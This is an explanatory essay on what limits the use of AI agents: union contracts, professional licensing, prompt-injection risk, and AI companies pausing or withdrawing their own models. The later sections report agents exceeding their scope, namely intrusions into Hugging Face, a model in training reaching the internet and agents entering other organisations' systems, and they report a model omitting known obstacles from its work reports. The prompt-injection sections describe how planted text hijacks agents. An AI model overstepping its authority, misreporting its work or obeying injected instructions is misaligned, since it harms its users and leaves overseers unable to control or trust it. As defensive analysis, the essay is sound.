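In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike for three days at ports on the American East and Gulf coasts, which handle more than half of the country's container traffic. According to CBS News' *Dockworkers and port operators strike labor deal, again dodging strike*, the union and port operators settled pay first. They did not agree on automation until January 2025, a week before a second strike was due to start.

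The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' group, raises dockworkers' top hourly wage from $39 to $63 by October 2029 and runs until 30 September 2030. Until then, employers may not develop terminals or use container equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", or operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely.

That leaves room for partial automation. An operator may run new yard cranes remotely, with software helping to place containers, but must control how each load moves. The employer must also assign one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at the same time, so it can't save money by having one person watch several cranes.

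An employer must give notice before buying other new technology and then negotiate staffing locally for up to 120 days. If the talks fail, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a new machine for most of a year, but it cannot veto machines that still need people. An operator that breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if the operator won't acknowledge the violation.

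It is hard to tell how much automation the contract prevents. The country's only three fully automated terminals are in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where a different union accepted automation in its 2008 contract. This difference between the coasts seems to support the willingness view, but some East Coast operators might have kept their crane drivers even without the contract. CBS News cites a Barcelona research centre that found no clear evidence in 2023 that automated terminals outperform conventional ones.

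Contract limits on automation have also proved difficult to enforce. Virginia's port authority installed automated yard cranes at Norfolk without consulting the ILA, and argued that the contract didn't bind it because the employer was a separate operating company. A federal judge dismissed the union's lawsuit in February 2026 on largely technical grounds, and the union can file again (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*).

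The ILA has also been willing to accept containers in return for a share of the savings. In 1960, when shipping lines were moving to containers, arbitrators ordered them to pay for each ton of containerised cargo that non-members loaded or unloaded away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents on conventional ships and a dollar on ships largely converted to containers. Carriers still pay the dollar rate, and part of it supplements dockworkers' wages.

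### Truck drivers and the legislatures

The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have a harder task because the companies developing driverless trucks mostly have no contract with them. A strike at a unionised haulier would not stop a start-up in Texas from running driverless trucks. The union has therefore asked legislators to require a human operator.

Legislatures have supported bills requiring human operators in autonomous trucks more often than governors have. California's governor vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024. Colorado's legislature passed one in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, arguing that it would stifle innovation and that driver error is the leading cause of accidents. CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks* describes a second attempt in 2026, which would have put the question to voters. The measure covered commercial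 vehicles over 26,000 pounds and would have expired after five years.

A 2024 Kentucky law required automated trucks weighing more than 62,000 pounds to carry a person, but only through July 2026, according to Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights*. In August, the Teamsters sued several California agencies over the state's self-driving truck rules (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026).

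The union has done better at blocking bills that would allow driverless vehicles. Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026) claims that such bills failed this year in every state where legislators introduced them, and names seven. This is a campaign statement, and its list omits Missouri, where two such bills had cleared a House committee. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, and in a state that doesn't already allow driverless vehicles, it has the same effect as a ban.

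Truck drivers cite both safety and jobs as reasons to keep a human driver. Nate McCarty, a Colorado driver of 22 years, told CBS News that the technology fails often and that removing drivers would take work from the next generation. The Colorado bill would have ended the driver requirement on a fixed date. If safety were the only concern, we would expect such bills to end it once trucks reached a certain crash rate.

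### Writers and actors

Hollywood's union contracts are closer to the question of AI agents because the studios want to use the same language and video models as everyone else. After the 2023 strikes, the studios agreed that AI is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material", according to WGAW's *Know Your Rights*. A studio may generate a screenplay with AI, but it must pay a writer hired to revise it as a first writer, not at the lower rate for a rewrite. According to WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, studios must also disclose AI-generated material to the writer and can't require writers to use AI. Studios can still use AI under these terms, but they lose much of the saving.

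The 2026 contract keeps those terms, and studios must now notify the Writers Guild in writing when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The guild can ask to discuss payment but has no right to it. More series will also have to employ two writers besides the head writer during production. Like the crane rule, this protects jobs by requiring a set number of people.

Actors worried about "synthetic performers", characters that AI generates without copying a particular person. Under their 2026 contract, a studio may use one in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital copy of one. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define the phrase. A producer has to notify the union and bargain, and an arbitrator can award damages greater than an actor's pay. The union's chief negotiator,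 Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty itself will deter studios.

The union had been expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after an AI-generated actress and similar to the container royalty. Studios that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned. The studios refused because they had not yet used synthetic performers and didn't want to set terms for a hypothetical case.

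| Agreement or rule | What it secures | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | No fully automated terminals; staffing minimums on new yard cranes | 30 September 2030 |
| Film and television writers | No AI writing credit; full first-writer pay on AI drafts | 1 May 2030 |
| Film and television actors | Bargaining and arbitration over synthetic performers | 30 June 2030 |
| Kentucky truck law | A person aboard heavy automated trucks | July 2026 |

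The three union contracts end within five months of one another in 2030. By then the employers will know much better how much automation would save them, and they may be more willing to sit through a strike. The contracts also cover only the companies that signed them. Shortly before actors in television animation ratified a similar deal in October, the union's president, Sean Astin, told members that "no agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch" (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

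### What a licence reserves

A licensing law usually lists acts, such as diagnosing an illness or representing someone in court, and makes it an offence to perform them without a licence. Applicants must earn a degree, complete supervised practice and pass an exam. An AI agent that passes the exam still can't get the licence, because only people are eligible.

Illinois goes further by restricting what licensed professionals may delegate to AI. Since August 2025, nobody there may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for scheduling and notes, but they can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces before using it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material, and it doesn't stop someone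 from discussing their depression with a general chatbot.

There was already some evidence that AI could help. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, people with depression who used a therapy chatbot improved much more than people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the chatbot's messages and the trial didn't compare it with a therapist, so it gives little support for unsupervised use. Illinois would forbid unsupervised use even with strong evidence.

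Utah, by contrast, announced an agreement in January 2026 with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce some of its rules against the company during the trial. The AI can renew about 190 common drugs but not controlled ones such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may issue later ones on its own.

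By the arithmetic used earlier, if the AI handled 250 renewals without an error, we could be 95% confident that it is right more than 98.8% of the time. That may be enough for a blood-pressure tablet the patient has taken for years, since a pharmacist still dispenses it and the patient can go back to a doctor. It would not be enough for a drug where one error in a hundred renewals could kill. Renewal is also the easiest part of prescribing, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

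A national change would need Congress, because federal law requires a licensed practitioner to authorise prescription drugs. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as a licensed practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. The bill went to committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Missouri's truck bills similarly treat the automated system as the "driver", so no person with a driving licence is needed. A legislature can remove a licensing barrier by changing a definition, without the profession's agreement.

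### Who may give legal advice

Every American state reserves the practice of law for lawyers, but states disagree about what counts as practicing law. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned a program that helped people fill in wills and other forms. Within months the state legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is not a substitute for a lawyer.

More ambitious products have met more resistance. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI dictate arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. Its chief executive dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 over its claims to offer a "robot lawyer", partly because the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Licensing rules stopped the courtroom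 plan, but the product probably wasn't reliable enough either.

The restrictions apply to people as well as software. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits in New York. A judge allowed it in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in September 2025 and told the judge to reconsider under a less demanding test. If New York can stop trained volunteers from giving this advice, it can probably stop an AI agent from giving it too.

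### Protecting the public or protecting incomes

Economists accept that licensing can help customers who can't judge quality themselves. A patient may not know that a doctor is incompetent until it is too late. But licensing also limits the number of competitors, which raises prices and the incomes of people who already hold a licence. Professions often defend their rules by appealing to both quality and their members' incomes, as the truck drivers do.

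The evidence on licensing varies by occupation. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages and reduced employment, with an average welfare loss of about 12% of the value the occupation produces for workers and customers. But Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that licensing midwives in the early twentieth century reduced maternal deaths.

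The closest comparison to a prescribing agent is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who can prescribe without a doctor's supervision in some states. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter rules on these nurses raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, with no sign of an effect on infant deaths. Chan and Chen (2022) found that in veterans' emergency departments, patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed longer and had more avoidable hospital admissions than those treated by doctors. Looser rules seem safe for routine care and riskier for emergencies, which supports starting with prescription renewals, as Utah did.

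The people who enforce licensing rules may also benefit from them. North Carolina's dental board, whose members were mostly practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop whitening teeth without a dental licence. The complaints that prompted the letters were mostly about low prices, with few about harm. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law. A board of doctors deciding whether an AI may renew prescriptions would have the same conflict of interest, but it would also know more than most people about what can go wrong.

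### How many workers the barriers cover

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 9.9% of employees as union members in 2024, including 32.2% of public-sector employees and 5.9% of private-sector employees. A little over a fifth of workers hold a licence. Together, the two groups cover at most about three in ten workers, and the actual share is lower because many workers, such as teachers and nurses, belong to both. Most union contracts also lack limits on automation like the dockworkers'.

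Unions and licensing are also poorly matched to the work that language models do best. In a Microsoft study of 200,000 conversations with the company's AI assistant, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) rated translators, writers, and sales and customer-service representatives among the occupations most exposed to AI, and people who draw blood or operate heavy machinery among the least.

| Occupation | Exposure to language-model agents | Union limits on automation | Licence |
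|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | High | Rare | No |
| Customer-service representative | High | Uncommon | No |
| Studio screenwriter | High | Yes, until 2030 | No |
| Lawyer | High for drafting and research | Rare | Yes |
| Doctor | High for records, low for physical care | Rare | Yes |
| East Coast dockworker | Low | Yes, until 2030 | Mostly no |

The exposure ratings are rough judgements, but they suggest that the toughest union contracts protect workers from automated cranes and trucks. Doctors and lawyers appear to have the best protection from AI agents, usually without needing a union.

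### Ways round the barriers

The easiest way to get around a licensing requirement is to have a licensed person sign for the agent's work. A lawyer may file a brief that an AI drafted, and a judge can punish the lawyer if it cites invented cases. The signature can be as symbolic as the human involvement in Uber's dismissals. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California has since required a licensed professional to make such decisions, but this does little if the professional can still approve a rejection without reviewing the claim.

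Customers can also do the work themselves, as lift passengers did once buttons replaced operators. A licence restricts what people do for others, so anyone may draft their own will or argue their own case with an agent's help. For people who can't afford a lawyer, an agent is often the only help available. Self-service works less well for prescriptions, because a pharmacy won't accept one that the patient wrote.

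Companies can get around union contracts and state truck laws by moving the work. An importer can use a different port, and a producer outside the studios' agreement can cast a synthetic actor. Licensing is harder to avoid this way because medical licences depend on where the patient is. A company in Utah can't use its state's trial to renew prescriptions for patients in Illinois.

Licensing barriers are strongest where the law reserves the final act, such as prescribing or appearing in court, for a licensed person and customers can't do without that act. They slow the removal of the last human more than they slow the use of agents for the work before it. Union contracts can be just as strict while they last, if the employer can't easily replace its workers or relocate.

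A software firm can let an agent write and release code without asking a union or a licensing board. The American body that runs engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The airline is nearly as free to use agents at its refund desk, because the clerks need no licence and any union would have to win limits on agents in its next contract.

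## How do security risks limit what agents are allowed to do?

Even if no law or union contract prevents an airline from letting an AI agent issue refunds, the airline has to expect that some passengers will try to trick the agent. A passenger could add a sentence to a claim saying that the airline has already approved a $2,000 payment. An employee would find the sentence suspicious, but the agent might take it as an instruction from the airline and pay.

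In *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Fortune (2025) notes that the text can be invisible to people, so a user looking at the same page may not notice anything wrong.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in the company's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. An email in the test inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter.

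Attackers have also used the method outside tests. In January 2026, someone filed a bug report with the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, who used an AI agent to sort incoming reports. The report's title contained an instruction to install a software package. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

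### Why developers still call it unsolved

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one body of text, whereas an ordinary payment program stores whatever a passenger types into a form and never treats it as a command. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on agents, calls current models' failure to reliably separate instructions from documents a basic weakness. Developers can train a model to give more weight to its user's instructions, but the review concludes that such defences only reduce the risk.

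Companies that sell agents also describe prompt injection as an unsolved problem. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and its help page on *Lockdown Mode* still called it a challenging research problem in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports very good test results for its browser agent but calls prompt injection "a moving target". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar warning from a researcher at OWASP, a software security foundation.

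Attacks have also become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that crude commands work less well on newer models, so attackers now rely more on deception. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack email that looked like a colleague's routine follow-up and worked in half of the tests. Filters that screen for harmful text usually miss such messages, because recognising one is much like recognising a lie.

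Airlines don't expect clerks to detect every lie, so they limit how much each clerk can pay out. OpenAI recommends limiting agents in the same way. It says "fully autonomous agents" must be able to deal safely with a hostile outside world. It expects that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person, but says using such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

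### Three permissions that are dangerous together

In June 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gave a well-known rule for judging the risk. An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". If any one is missing, an attacker can't use the agent to steal data this way.

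An attacker who wants to cause damage doesn't need the agent to send anything out. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a technical director at the security company Check Point described a firm whose agents read its security logs to look for attacks. Intruders hid an instruction in the data, and an agent stopped recording their activity, which it could do because it was able to change the logging itself.

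A firm can therefore reduce the risk by taking away one of the three permissions, but each choice makes the agent less useful.

| What the firm removes | How it can do so | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Have the agent browse without logging in to the user's accounts | Handle tasks that need those accounts |
| Untrusted content | Let it open only approved websites | Search the open web or read strangers' emails |
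| The power to send or change things | Give it read-only access, or have a person approve each action | Finish the job alone |

The refund agent has to read letters from strangers, so the airline can't keep untrusted content away from it. The airline could show the agent only the booking in question, so that a letter that tricked it couldn't expose other passengers' details. It would then have to decide whether the agent may pay refunds. If the agent may, passengers can share a trick that works, which is another reason for the daily limit on payments suggested earlier.

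### How well the defences work

Developers usually combine several defences. Some mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, or train the model to ignore commands in that text. Others scan incoming text for signs of an attack. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the methods for marking off instructions protect the current request but hold no lasting description of what the agent is for. Anthropic's browser agent relies partly on the mechanism used in Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier that blocks actions that don't match the user's request. OpenAI has software that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party and either blocks the transfer or asks the user.

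Anthropic's defenses against attacks on its browser agent have improved quickly. In August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time when the agent worked without approval, and 11.2% with added safeguards. Willison (2025) called the lower figure a "catastrophic failure rate". In November, Anthropic reported that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. It still considered a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

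By August 2026, Anthropic's newest models had defeated every attack in an older test, so the company switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. Opus 4.5 failed against these 16.7% of the time, even with the best safeguards available in November 2025. The newer Claude Opus 5 failed 3.8% of the time on its own and never with the full set of current safeguards. No recent model with those safeguards failed more than 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic judged all the successful attacks low in severity.

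Anthropic changed its grading and some model settings as well as the attacks, so the figures of 1.4% and 16.7% aren't strictly comparable. But they show how much an agent's measured resistance depends on who is attacking it. A pilot is informative only if later claims resemble the test cases, and attackers look for claims that don't. They can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

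Training models on more attacks doesn't always make them safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm retrained small models on collections of successful attacks. In three of four comparisons, the larger collection produced the weaker defence, probably because it contained many versions of the same few attacks. The researchers' own method, which trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, stopped more than 99.5% of standard attacks. Attackers who kept adapting still succeeded in up to 10% of cases that the researchers had chosen as weak spots.

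In one test, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than the researchers' method, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of users' tasks because the filter removed documents the agent needed. A firm that judges agents only by how many attacks they resist could pay for one that completes few tasks.

### What organisations have withheld

The bluntest response is to ban the agent. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage from February 2026, says that major technology companies banned OpenClaw over fears about privacy and unpredictable behaviour. It names Meta, whose alignment director lost hundreds of emails to the agent. The risks went beyond prompt injection. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, where a stranger could read the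 agent's passwords and its owner's messages.

Other restrictions remove only some of an agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information, such as executives. It turns off agent mode and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. Companies that use it can choose which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them that letting ChatGPT read from a trusted app is less risky than letting it make changes there. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the model from reading hidden instructions, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data will leak.

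Anthropic similarly lets companies restrict its browser agent to approved websites. Brave, which makes a competing browser, has published research warning that every AI-powered browser is exposed to attacks of this kind.

Firms also report keeping agents away from important data. In a survey of 500 large companies by the IT firm Infosys and HfS Research, only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. 16% thought their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents, and almost 60% said even their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks. The survey report concluded that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". That is too strong, because some of these firms may be containing agents that are too easy to manipulate, which is a limit on capability.

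The survey came out before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), published in September, reports that firms now assume an agent may exceed its instructions, so they restrict which systems it can reach and decide in advance when a person must step in. A manager at the security company TrendAI recommended several agents with narrow jobs over one with access to everything, so that a single bad decision does less damage. VentureBeat's surveys fit this account, as they found firms becoming more cautious between July and August. However, the Business Standard article mostly quotes people whose companies sell technology or security services.

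### Will security keep agents restricted?

Anthropic's browser agent is good evidence that better defences lead companies to loosen limits on agents. In August 2025, Anthropic advised users against letting it act without approval. A year later, it was available on every paid plan and could approve its own safe actions by default. Anthropic attributes its confidence to the improved defences. OpenAI likewise plans to remove the "Elevated Risk" labels on some of its features once it has sufficiently reduced the dangers.

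Cheaper models are also catching up in resisting attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attacks in coding and computer use. It did worse than those models on a separate benchmark, so a firm that picks a cheaper model may still need tighter limits on what its agents can do.

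But models also become better attackers as they improve. OpenAI trained a model to find attacks on its own browser agent and expects that model to improve as the underlying models do. With safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, compared with 3.3% for an early version of Haiku 5.5.

Stronger attackers could also weaken the restrictions on agents. Firms often give an agent a computer account with few privileges, so that it can do little harm if someone hijacks it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that in a mid-October run, OpenAI's agents produced 948 working ways for such an account to take full control of a Linux machine, at about $1,280 each. OpenAI warned that on a computer without the latest patches, a limited account should be treated as giving a well-resourced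 attacker full control. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also reached other organisations' real systems during security tests this year.

The same agents write patches, so companies that update their systems quickly may benefit overall, though they will have more patches to install. Google counted 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in August, up from 5,045 in January.

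The loss from attacks also depends on how many people attempt them, which depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a successful trick costs the airline $2,000.

| Claims that contain an attack | Attacks that succeed | Average loss per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% | $0.20 |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | $5 |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | $50 |

A $20 check that catches 80% of these attacks is worth its cost only in the last case. But if the airline stops checking, more passengers may attempt these attacks, and those who succeed may tell others. The airline could then have good reason to bring checks back even if the agent is no worse than before. Security limits will probably ease first for tasks where an attacker has little to gain, such as comparing hotel prices, and last longest for agents that can move money or open confidential files.

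### Capability or willingness

Security restrictions partly reflect limits in an agent's capability. If strangers could talk a refund agent into paying them money they aren't owed, it can safely be given little autonomy, however well it handles honest claims. An agent that reliably ignored outside instructions would need fewer restrictions.

Willingness also matters, because organisations that use the same model make different choices about security. One company can switch on Lockdown Mode while another lets ChatGPT's agent browse freely. Some of that difference depends on the stakes, since a law firm with clients' secrets has more to lose than a travel blog, but both would still have to choose even with better models. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs, which the vendor can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch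 changes.

Observers also disagree about how much risk from prompt injection people will accept. The Decoder argued in December 2025 that using agents for banking or confidential documents was hard to justify until developers fixed this flaw. O'Reilly thinks the economic benefits make widespread adoption inevitable whatever the security risks.

Better defences wouldn't remove Willison's objection to letting an agent use his logged-in browser. He would let a trusted friend use it only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and he points out that an AI system can't be held accountable in this way. Anthropic's browser agent could show how many people share his reluctance, because users can switch off automatic approval. Those who do so even as successful attacks become very rare are probably keeping control for reasons other than the agent's record.

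## Do AI companies hold back their own agents?

AI companies are the hardest test of the willingness view. They know their models better than any customer does, and few outsiders can stop them from using agents internally. They also gain the most from speed, because an agent that does AI research helps build its successor. If even these companies kept tight control of agents that worked well, institutional caution would have to be very strong. If they hand over work as fast as their models improve, the airline's caution is more likely to fade.

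The test is a little unfair to developers, because they use a model before anyone knows its faults. They have more reason to be careful than an airline that buys the same model months later.

### How much they delegate

Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising the work. It also reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. People can't follow that many agents step by step. Checking each one for just a minute an hour would take 500 people working full time.

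Engineers probably review code less thoroughly now too. According to a Fudan University summary of figures that Anthropic published in June, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May, and engineers were merging roughly eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Unless Anthropic has hired many more engineers, each must now read much more code, read it faster or leave more checking to software.

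OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose research priorities and often have to step in on longer tasks.

The companies made these measurements themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share, and OpenAI judged whether it had reached a goal it had defined itself. Both companies also benefit from appearing to be ahead. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the general direction, though METR attributed most of the speed-up to people using AI as an assistant.

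### What they withdrew, and for how long

During the same year, both companies took some work away from their agents or delayed new models.

| What the company held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | Its behaviour during internal use | Limited access restored by 20 July |
| OpenAI: research runs with code or internet tools, and much of its training | The July intrusion at Hugging Face | Two weeks for most of the halted training; until 28 August for the largest run |
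| OpenAI: parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra, and its release | Test results on 7 August | Release began on 3 September |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Its agents' intrusions during security tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November |
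| Anthropic: first stage of training for its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, until January |

The model in the first row was useful. OpenAI credits it with work that led to the disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). OpenAI still withdrew the model when staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company then added new tests, began monitoring whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring access for some of them.

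After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and decided about the other work case by case. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When the largest run restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).

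OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays". Some of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. In the airline example, a check also cost a fifth as much as settling the claim, but here software does the checking. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, so monitoring it would cost about $480. Paying people to read the same logs would cost far more.

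OpenAI delayed Astra because of test results, not an incident. The tests could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, so the company's own safety rules required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The delay lasted less than four weeks from the announcement to the first release.

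OpenAI's September pause is the clearest case of a company taking its best agents away from its own staff. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause covered internal use as well as training, and that both resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. During the pause, it cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents look for ways out of them. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, which had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, had not verified its repairs.

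### The replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived nearly two months later.

The successor, GPT-6.2, did not clearly meet a much higher standard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rates the model about level with the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. That fault resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be better than the model it replaced. But the delay seems to have returned the product line to roughly where it was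 in September, with one fault worse.

Holding back a release also does little to limit delegation inside the company. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6.2 Astra before customers could. In November, employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones. They said their employers were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises the Axios report, reports no across-the-board decision to do either. If the companies kept future models in-house, they would appear restrained to the public while still using the agents themselves. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk.

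### Competition and the calls to slow down

Competition gives both companies a reason to keep pauses short. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Its chief executive has since argued for going slower, and in September Amodei called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, for government and industry to manage the pace together, and for coordination with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants federal law to limit the speed of development,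 which would bind rivals as well.

Amodei also announced a six-week pause in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model and better alignment, and that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, six weeks is a real sacrifice, which the February policy did not clearly require. Smaller research projects continue, however, and Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

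Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to proceed. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. The author still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because its share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who would be better placed to confirm such a delay.

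*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, raises a different objection. Anthropic says it stays near the front so that rivals will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes them to move faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the strategy would still work to some extent from behind.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to pass a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure of that level is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that this measure is hard to use because each company tests on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the score. The proposal does not bind any developer, including OpenAI.

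### A brake that works mostly after the fact

In three of the seven cases in the table, the companies acted before any harm, mainly by delaying the training or release of new models. But when they took tools or access away from agents that were already working, they were nearly always reacting to something the agents had done. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI also stopped internal work with it that did not yet meet the new security rules.

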